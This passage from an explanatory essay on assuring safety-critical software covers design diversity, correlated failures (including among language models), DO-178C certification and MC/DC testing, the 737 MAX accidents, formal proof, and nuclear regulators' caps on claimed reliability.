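The comparison with people is less certain than the counts. Many human drivers never report their crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figure using a national estimate of underreporting, which may not fit each city. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its own cars look worse by comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024. It used Waymo's mileage but judged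 for itself which crashes a person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's service has been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than ordinary drivers on the same kinds of street. They provide little evidence about other companies, most of which do not publish how far their cars drive. They also do not cover freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison, or snow, which rarely falls in the cities studied.

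They also do not yet establish a lower death rate. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes and does not publish one separately. Its death rate seems likely to be well below the human one, given how rare serious injuries have been, but this is an inference from a related measure.

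The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as normal in vehicle safety research, and it is a reasonable way to estimate the service's effect so far. To judge whether the next release is safe, Waymo relies instead on its own approval process and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Frequent updates would be a problem for any claim that rested on mileage alone.

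At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. If a given kind of accident had never happened in that time, we could be 95 percent confident that its rate was below 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The death rate with human drivers, converted the same way, is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Matching human drivers is therefore a slightly easier target than Butler and Finelli's threshold for ultra-high reliability. Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is about 270 times stricter than the human rate. At its spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet would need nearly four centuries without such an accident to support the aviation figure at 95 percent confidence.

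## Backup programs and the assumption that they fail independently

Copies of a program share its design faults, so the usual backup method is design diversity, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job. One program may then work when another fails. If the programs failed independently, engineers could also get around the limits of testing by measuring a modest failure rate for each program and multiplying the rates to estimate how often all of them would fail together.

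### The arithmetic of voting

Butler and Finelli work through the case of three versions whose outputs go to a voter, which passes on the majority answer. Engineers call this N-version programming, here with N = 3. The system fails on an input only if at least two versions fail on it. If each version fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

3p² − 2p³,

or about 3p² when p is small. With p at 10⁻⁶ per run, the system fails with probability 3 × 10⁻¹² per run. At one run a second, that is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, well below the threshold for ultra-high reliability. A single version would fail about once every twelve days.

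Testers could support a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ for each version, at 99 percent confidence, with 53 days of failure-free runs, while testing the whole system directly against the hourly figure would take nearly 50,000 years. But the shorter tests can replace the longer one only if the versions fail independently. Otherwise, Butler and Finelli note, the same three versions could together have any chance of failing in an hour from zero to about 1 percent.

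### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Engineers were already using pairs of programs in the Airbus A310's flap controls and in Swedish railway signalling, and someone had suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

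Knight and Leveson had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

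The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times if failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, but the evidence was stronger than that level suggests, because the count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

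One pair of programs shows how strong the dependence could be. A version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them. The California version failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for only one of the two angles such points can form. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

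### The criticism and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and from three of his former students. They argued that the experiment had measured a casual programming process rather than N-version programming. They said the specification was only six pages long, the programmers were students doing coursework, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. In a later UCLA experiment with six programs and stricter rules, the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

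Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the students had already tested their own programs. They also argued that the long UCLA specification made the programs more alike, because it prescribed algorithms as well as results.

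Their best point is that the UCLA team counted identical faults rather than failures on the same inputs. A voter compares outputs, so joint failures matter even when the faults behind them differ. Many of the joint failures in the 1986 experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs. The UCLA team had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA group that included one of the critics tested this with 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

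The critics may still be right that a stricter process would produce fewer joint failures, and small student programs are weak evidence about professional ones. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their result might not extend to other applications. They also did not claim that diversity is useless. Averaged over all possible trios of their programs, majority voting reduced the failure probability from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced it to about 10⁻⁶.

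*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that in other controlled experiments, too, several versions together were more reliable on average than one, sometimes much more so. But some of Knight and Leveson's trios were less reliable than some of their single programs, so the average is little help to someone who has to approve a particular system.

### Hard inputs

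The students had no contact, so why did their programs fail together? When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had given them most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already built a model on this idea. They imagine all the programs that teams might write for a job, and define the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the share of those programs that would fail on it. If two teams work separately, both their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arrive in service gives

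chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Engineers get the first term by multiplying the two failure probabilities. The variance is never negative, so on average two separately written programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. They fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that every program handles the same 99 percent of inputs correctly, and that a tenth of all programs fail on each of the remaining, hard inputs. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. Two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ we would get by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. If one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the other fails too is one in ten rather than one in a thousand.

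Adding more versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, each version fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. Five versions would bring a voting system's failure probability below 10⁻⁹ if the failures were independent, but it takes seventeen when difficulty varies across inputs by a plausible amount. If more than half of all possible programs would fail on a particular input, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

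### Making the versions different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if managers make them work differently, for example with different programming languages or test methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

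chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. In the example above, if only half of the inputs that are hard under one method are also hard under the other, the chance of joint failure drops from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. If no input is hard under both, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

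This is a good reason to make the versions different, but it does not provide a number. Littlewood and colleagues currently see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. A manager also has to consider how good each method is, because a very different method that produces much worse programs can make the pair less reliable.

Versions written from the same specification also share its mistakes. Airbus uses diverse software on the A330, but this did not prevent the Qantas pitch-down, in which the computers did what they were designed to do. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and systems engineers that help to catch errors in the requirements.

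### Measuring joint failures

Engineers who cannot assume how often versions fail together could try to measure it, but Butler and Finelli point out that this takes as much testing as the original problem. In a three-version system, any two versions failing together is enough to cause a system failure, so the probability of each joint failure enters the formula for system failure on its own, not multiplied by other small numbers. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would therefore have to show that each pair fails together less often than that.

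Even a long test can fail to reveal that versions don't fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, a given pair would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours, and the system would have a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92 percent chance of revealing none. Testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

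Experiments like Knight and Leveson's cannot show whether very reliable programs fail independently either, because such experiments produce enough joint failures to analyse only if the programs fail fairly often. They can, however, refute independence for mediocre programs.

### A backup simple enough to be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a partial solution, which is to make a different kind of claim about each program. Channel A does the whole job and is too complex to be free of faults, so engineers estimate its probability of failure on demand (pfd). Channel B does only what is essential, such as shutting the system down, and is simple enough that it may have no faults, so they estimate the probability that it has at least one.

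Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, set out why these two numbers can be multiplied:

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance that both fail is therefore no greater than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Someone who already knows A's pfd learns nothing more about whether A will fail on the next demand from hearing that B is imperfect. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

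chance of system failure ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect).

A hard demand can make both programs fail together, so multiplying their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) can understate the system's pfd. But the demand doesn't affect whether B is imperfect, because any fault in B was there before the demand arrived. Multiplying A's pfd by the probability that B is imperfect therefore gives an upper bound on the system's pfd. If both are 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁶. This is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

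The doubt that remains is about the assessor's knowledge. Nobody knows either number exactly, and an assessor who learned that A was worse than expected might well become less sure of B, for example because both teams could have misread the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a third estimate, C, the probability that some common cause defeats both channels. As the chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains, the system's pfd is then

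C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates for the two channels. With C at 10⁻⁵ and the others at 10⁻³, this comes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the common cause contributes ten times as much as the product. Claiming 10⁻⁹ would require an assessor to put the chance of a shared misunderstanding below one in a billion, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could justify that. The abstract of a later paper, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, still describes dependence between the assessor's beliefs as a remaining problem.

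Burns and Littlewood argue that the two beliefs can be independent for one kind of failure, missing a deadline, assuming the deadlines themselves are correct. Engineers measure how long A's tasks take but calculate the longest time that B's could take, and the two methods share no assumptions. Burns and Littlewood therefore think it is reasonable to claim a rate of missed deadlines below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

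Burns and Littlewood also give an example of how confidence in perfection can be misplaced. In 1994, researchers published a proof about the timing of messages on a network used in cars, and manufacturers relied on it to check the systems in at least 20 million vehicles. In 2007, other researchers found a flaw in the proof, although Burns and Littlewood say the flaw would not have caused missed deadlines.

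The arrangement also requires that a simple program can do the backup's job. Shutting down a reactor is a good candidate because it puts the plant in a safe state. An airliner cannot stop in flight, so its backup has to keep flying the aircraft, and it is much harder to support a claim that such a program is perfect.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Cost used to be one of the main objections to design diversity, since writing three versions costs roughly three times as much as writing one. Large language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. Others compare several models' answers and trust the ones the models agree on. How well either practice works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

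Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites two studies from 2025. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that their errors were substantially correlated. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

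Correlated errors can greatly weaken a cross-check. Suppose two models each answer 5 percent of questions wrongly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25 percent of questions. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 2.5 percent, ten times as many. When both are wrong, comparing their answers alerts the user only if the answers differ.

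Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests one reason for the trend. As AI models improve, they stop failing on easy questions, so their remaining errors are mostly on hard ones. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since the test would mark all the good models wrong for giving the right answer. Overlapping training data is another plausible cause, and a more worrying one, because it could lead many models to make the same mistakes even on easy questions.

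These measurements make it unsafe to assume that models fail independently just because they come from different companies. They do not show how often programs written by different models would fail on the same inputs, which would need a separate measurement. Tan concludes that agreement between models is a signal that has to be calibrated against correctness for each task. That calibration needs a reliable oracle and enough test cases to catch the models being wrong together.

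## How aviation certifies software without a failure probability

Aviation regulators want each catastrophic failure condition to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but they don't require developers to show that a program fails that rarely. Developers must instead show that they specified, built and checked the program in an approved way. Engineers call this approach development assurance, and DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, contains its rules for airborne software.

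RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish the document jointly. The first version appeared in 1982 and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in 1992 (Holloway and Graydon, *Explicate ’78*, 2018). DO-178C, finished in 2011, mostly corrected the text and came with supplements on newer techniques, so findings about DO-178B largely apply to it too. The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the airworthiness rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

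Littlewood and Strigini quote the reasoning of the committee that wrote the standard. The committee hoped to set numerical requirements, so it examined techniques for estimating how likely errors were to remain after verification, but it concluded that no available method gave results it could trust enough. Daniels and Tudor quote a similar warning from DO-178C, that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". A safety engineer can therefore include a failure rate for a pump or a sensor in the calculations for an aircraft, but not for the control software.

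### Five levels

Safety engineers first work out the worst effect that a failure of the program could have, and this sets its software level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate of that failure condition, per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 |
| E | None | – | 0 |

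An objective is something that the developers must achieve, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements, and they can usually choose how. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the number of objectives for each of Levels A to D. The failure conditions have tolerated rates, but the objectives are all about correctness, and the higher levels just have more of them. Rushby therefore asks why more evidence that a program is correct should mean that it fails less often, and explains the connection using the probability of perfection. This explanation requires Level A software to be more likely to be perfect than Level B software, but nobody has to believe that it is perfect.

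That explains the direction of the effect but not its size. Level A adds one objective to Level B (a stricter measure of test coverage) and requires independent checks more often. It is hard to see why this would make failures a hundred times rarer. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) cites an analysis of software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. Tools that examine code without running it found no significant difference between the anomaly rates of Level A and Level B programs. Anomalies in code do not necessarily cause failures, so Level A may still be worth its cost. But Daniels knew of no public data on the defect rate achieved at any level.

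### One function at Level A

An airliner's ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise after touchdown to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. If the program that controls them raised them in flight, the aircraft could crash. Safety engineers therefore class that failure as catastrophic, so the program must meet the objectives for Level A.

1. **Requirements.** System engineers give the software team a requirement that the spoilers deploy only on the ground. The team turns this into high-level requirements and then into low-level ones that a programmer can code from directly. One might be "deploy if the pilot has armed the spoilers and either the landing gear carries weight or the wheels are spinning". If the team adds a requirement of its own, such as how long a sensor signal must last before it counts, it must report this to the safety engineers.
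2. **Tracing.** The team links each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. The links also run backwards, so a line of code that nobody can trace to a requirement has no approved reason to be there.
3. **Reviews.** Reviewers check each description against the one above it. They ask whether the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, whether the requirements are accurate and consistent, and whether the code matches the design.
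4. **Tests.** Testers write their tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would tend to repeat its mistakes. They cover normal landings and abnormal conditions, such as a sensor that sends impossible values, and they run tests on the type of computer that will fly.
5. **Coverage.** The team measures how much of the code those tests exercised and investigates whatever they missed.
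6. **Independence.** For many of these objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

The FAA relies heavily on company employees it has approved as its representatives to oversee this work. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest, but he notes the argument that an insider may know the system better than an outside reviewer would.

Each check compares one description of the program with another. In work for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the standard's unstated argument and found that it is based on correctness. By this argument, the software is acceptably safe if its requirements faithfully refine what the system engineers asked for and the code satisfies them. The argument relies on a separate safety process to get the system requirements right.

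### Modified condition/decision coverage

The extra objective at Level A is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a logical expression in the program, like the spoiler rule, and a condition is one of its parts. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

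The spoiler rule has three conditions. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Weight on gear | Wheels spinning | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, so they show that arming affects the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for weight, and tests 3 and 4 for spinning wheels. Tests 1 and 3 alone would satisfy Level B, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. A program that ignored the arming switch would pass both but fail test 2.

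Testing all eight combinations would be better, and easy here, but the number of combinations doubles with each added condition, and some decisions in real avionics have 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take 69 billion tests, or about 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests.

A set of tests this small can miss errors. Suppose the programmer misreads "either" and writes a rule that deploys the spoilers if exactly one of the last two conditions is true. The program passes all four tests, and they still achieve full MC/DC. Yet it leaves the spoilers down whenever the gear carries weight and the wheels are spinning, as on almost any normal landing. A tester working from the requirements would surely include a normal landing and find the error, but MC/DC does not require that test.

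Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If everyone forgot that the spoilers must stay down during a go-around, when the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, the code would contain no condition for a test to exercise. Full coverage also does not establish an upper bound on a program's failure rate, because testers do not draw the test inputs from the operational profile.

MC/DC helps find faults. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tried it on about 6,000 lines of software that controlled the orientation of the scientific satellite HETE-2. They first tested the program against its specification, then measured coverage and added tests to fill the gaps. Much of the untested code handled errors, which rarely arise in ordinary simulations.

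One fault they found concerned the satellite's solar paddles. Programmers had changed the record of whether the paddles were open from one bit to four, one for each paddle, but parts of the code still expected the old format. The program therefore used the wrong inertia figures once the paddles were open. The effect was too small to notice in the earlier simulations, but the coverage analysis showed that one branch of the code never ran. Another added test, which simulated a faulty magnetometer reading, crashed the program.

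Measuring coverage and writing the extra tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson found that a weaker criterion would have missed one of the problems, though that problem was harmless. They acknowledge that their study of a single program is not conclusive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many respondents called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

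Rushby notes that MC/DC does more than make testing thorough. Tests written from the requirements can cover every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so MC/DC forces teams to write detailed requirements. It also exposes code that no requirement calls for. A company that replaced MC/DC with another kind of thorough testing might lose both benefits without realising it.

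### An unprovable requirement and an insufficient method

Littlewood and Strigini took the standard's position to mean that regulators require a very low failure probability but adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody can prove that a program achieves that probability. They did not object to the good practices themselves, but argued that these provide far less assurance than the target requires. If regulators derived 10⁻⁹ from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, the figure has to cover every cause of failure, including design faults. Software still contributes to that risk when it is left out of the calculation.

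Daniels and Tudor argue from the service record that the situation is less unsatisfactory than Littlewood and Strigini had claimed. In 2022 they counted 27,012 commercial jets in service, and the industry had nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor. In that time, they write, investigators had not blamed any hull loss in passenger service on a failure of software developed under those standards to implement its requirements correctly.

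This is a substantial record. If each of those jets flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet accumulates about 80 million hours annually, so its total since 1992 may well exceed a billion. A billion hours without such a loss would put the average rate below 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95 percent confidence, for all the software on an aircraft taken together. No test programme could have come close to that. (The estimate is generous, since many of those hours belong to aircraft whose software predates DO-178B.)

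Regulators have to approve each new aircraft type before it has a service record, and even a successful type takes decades to build one. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, considers the Airbus A320 family's record of about 10⁸ hours without a catastrophic software failure. From that record, an assessor with no prior beliefs could give only an even chance of another 10⁸ hours without such a failure, and a 1 in 11 chance for the 10⁹ hours that the fleet might still fly.

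It is also unclear how much the standard has contributed to aviation software's safety record. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, call the argument from history unconvincing because careful developers might produce safe software and also comply with the standard, without compliance being what makes the software safe. Some participants at a workshop they organised thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Rushby lists other possible causes, such as the industry's habit of investigating every accident, the long experience of a few suppliers, and close supervision by Boeing and Airbus. He worried in 2011 that outsourcing was weakening some of these.

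Rushby also made a rough estimate of what Level A achieves. At the time, no crash had been attributed to software, but one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents had been. The programs involved had flown far fewer than 10⁹ hours, so he thought the failure rate of recent software might be about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He supposed that extensive testing of aircraft as complete systems could limit an imperfect program's failure rate to about 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴. He makes clear that these figures are guesses, but they suggest that Level A work alone falls far short of one-in-a-billion assurance.

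### From a good process to a good product

Certifying software under DO-178C means inferring how a program will behave from how its team worked. One way to test that inference is to apply Littlewood and Strigini's formula to the method's past record. If an assessor starts with no knowledge of the method and it then succeeds on all n programs, the probability that the next program succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the probability that it falls short is 1/(n + 2). That is about 4.5 percent after 20 successes and still about 1 percent after 100. Reaching Rushby's figure of 1 in 10,000 from the record alone would take 9,998 successes and no failures.

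Even this probably overstates what the method can show. Few airborne programs have flown enough hours to count as proven successes, and most of those are old. The earlier projects must also resemble the new one for their record to count as evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar enough to building a fly-by-wire system, and they know of no accepted way to measure that similarity.

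Engineers have good reasons to think that the reviews and tests DO-178C requires remove faults, and a program that misses 10⁻⁹ may still achieve 10⁻⁸, which would rarely lead to an accident. But an assessor who accepts software on these grounds relies on a prior belief that needs justifying, and the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) finds the general link between process and software quality too weak to justify it. In a factory, a sample of identical items is informative about the rest, but software teams hardly ever make the same thing twice, and even an organisation with the best process can produce a seriously flawed program.

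DO-178C itself does little to justify the belief. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed its argument, they often found no stated reason why a group of objectives should be enough to achieve the group's purpose. The committee that wrote the standard had tried to write a full rationale. Its members largely agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary, but disagreed about why, and even more about which objectives should apply at which software level.

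Daniels warns that companies under pressure to cut costs argue that some objectives are unnecessary, and if nobody knows why the standard works, they might drop one that matters. He proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D, while a second would verify it to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A. Counting the defects found and measuring the effort at each stage would show what each level adds. One such experiment would be better evidence than the industry has published so far, though it would not show how often the remaining defects cause failures.

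### What the process missed in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both accidents involved the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. Daniels and Tudor write that the software implemented its requirements correctly, but that the requirements led it to apply full nose-down trim after an angle-of-attack sensor failed.

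MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and it could activate again after the pilots had countered it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. In the accidents, the crews faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

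The severity of a failure determines the software level, so an error in the safety assessment can lower the level as well as leave a dangerous requirement in place. Adding more Level A objectives would not have corrected the error. Reviewers would have traced the code to the requirement for nose-down trim and found that the code complied, and testers would have confirmed that the trim moved as specified. Full MC/DC would have shown that each condition in the logic independently affected the outcome of its decision.

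The software did differ from what Boeing intended in one respect. Every aircraft was supposed to have a warning that the two sensors disagreed, but the delivered software activated it only on aircraft with an optional display. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor in the first crash. The process therefore also let through an ordinary mismatch between software and requirements, although this mismatch did not push the nose down.

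The accidents also show how much the service-record defence depends on its wording. In 2014 Daniels wrote that nobody had ascribed a hull loss in passenger service to software failure. The 2022 version rules out only failures to implement requirements correctly, so MCAS does not count against it. The narrower claim is legitimate as a claim about DO-178C, whose purpose is to make software match its requirements. It is much weaker as evidence that airborne software is safe, because it leaves out what seems to be the main way such software contributes to accidents. If a defect in the specification counts as a fault, as the Qantas accident gave good reason to think it should, then software failures destroyed both aircraft.

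Flawed requirements had contributed to accidents before the 737 MAX. Daniels and Tudor describe an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, partly because a requirement allowed the ground spoilers and thrust reversers to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered weight, which delayed their deployment on that landing. Rushby, writing before the 737 MAX accidents, had already concluded that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. If he is right, DO-178C is good at ensuring that software implements its requirements correctly, and the larger risk lies in writing those requirements.

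### What formal proof adds

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini believed proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said they had not yet done so for any. There is a good case that two later projects have achieved this.

The first is CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, so a fault in it can make a correct program misbehave. Leroy's team proved that if CompCert successfully translates a program whose behaviour the C language defines, the translation does only what the original program allows. A program called a proof checker verified each logical step of the proof.

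Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested this with Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs. They compared the results from different compilers and treated any disagreement as a sign of a bug. In 2011 they reported that three years of testing had revealed more than 325 bugs, and that every compiler they tested had at some point silently produced wrong code. CompCert's errors of this kind came from parts that the proof did not cover. They also found that CompCert's model of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. They then tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations.

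Testing alone could not have justified that much confidence. Six years of testing without a wrong translation limits the estimated failure rate only for programs like those Csmith generates, whereas the theorem covers all programs that meet its conditions. But the tests also exposed mistakes in parts and assumptions that the proof did not cover.

The second project is seL4, an operating system core, or kernel, of about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that this code meets its formal specification. The proof rules out whole classes of fault, such as writing beyond the end of a block of memory. It depended on the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code being correct, although later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing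 tools and methods, while designing and writing the kernel took roughly two.

Aviation already makes some use of formal verification, which a supplement to DO-178C covers. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that two aircraft manufacturers saved money by using it for some checks they had previously done by testing. Part of the saving came during maintenance, because a tool can repeat a proof after each change. Several of these writers work for Airbus, Dassault and a company that sells verification tools, so they know the subject well but also have an interest in the findings.

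The same caution applies to a 2018 experiment that Daniels and Tudor describe. Three people each used a different method to check car software that contained 48 planted errors. All three methods found all 48, but a formal tool took 60 to 80 percent less time and also found an error that nobody had planted. Tudor works for the company that makes the tool.

A proof still relies on a description of the world, which may be wrong. The proof itself may also contain an error, but Littlewood and Strigini call the first problem more fundamental. Better tools can greatly reduce only the second. For example, a team could have proved that MCAS met its requirements, and the software on both aircraft that crashed would still have met them.

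Formal methods can also help earlier, when engineers decide on the requirements. Rushby recommends using them to check system requirements against safety properties. An engineer might have used a tool to check whether a single faulty sensor could drive the 737 MAX's trim to its nose-down limit, and the tool could have shown that this was possible. But someone first has to think of the question and describe the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots' likely reactions accurately enough for the result to be useful.

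Cost has been the main obstacle to wider use of formal verification, and AI could reduce it. Engineers can accept a proof from an AI system without trusting the system, because a proof checker applies the same rules to every proof. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems wrote long machine-checked proofs, but the best-known ones are in mathematics, where the statement to prove is usually settled in advance. They are good evidence that proofs are becoming less laborious to write. It is less clear whether verifying real software has become cheaper overall, because a team must also write the specification, model the hardware and check that both match the aircraft. To answer that convincingly, researchers would need to compare the full cost of projects on the scale of seL4, with and without AI, including the hours people spend deciding whether the theorem is the right one.

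## How nuclear regulators limit what they ask of software

If nobody can show that a program fails less than once in ten million demands, engineers can design the plant so that no program has to be that reliable. British nuclear regulators take this approach by limiting the reliability that an operator may claim for any one computer-based system. Where a plant needs more protection than that, they expect a second system that works differently.

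Suppose a fault that calls for a shutdown occurs once a year, and the designers want the reactor to go unprotected less than once in ten million years. A single protection system would need a pfd of 10⁻⁷, which takes 46 million failure-free tests to support at 99 percent confidence. Two systems with pfds of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ would also be enough if they failed independently, and supporting those figures takes only 4,600 and 46,000 tests. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years, one system with a pfd of 10⁻³ would meet the same goal.

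### The British cap

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Britain. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), sets 10⁻⁴ as the lowest pfd that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. An earlier issue, from 2008, set the same limit. Both issues allow a lower figure if software engineering improves enough.

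An operator who offers no detailed justification can claim only about 0.3, meaning that the system may fail on three demands in ten. To claim more, the operator needs two kinds of evidence, which the industry calls legs:

- **Production excellence:** evidence that the supplier specified, built and tested the system well.
- **Independent confidence-building:** an examination of the finished system by people who did not build it, preferably using different methods from the supplier's.

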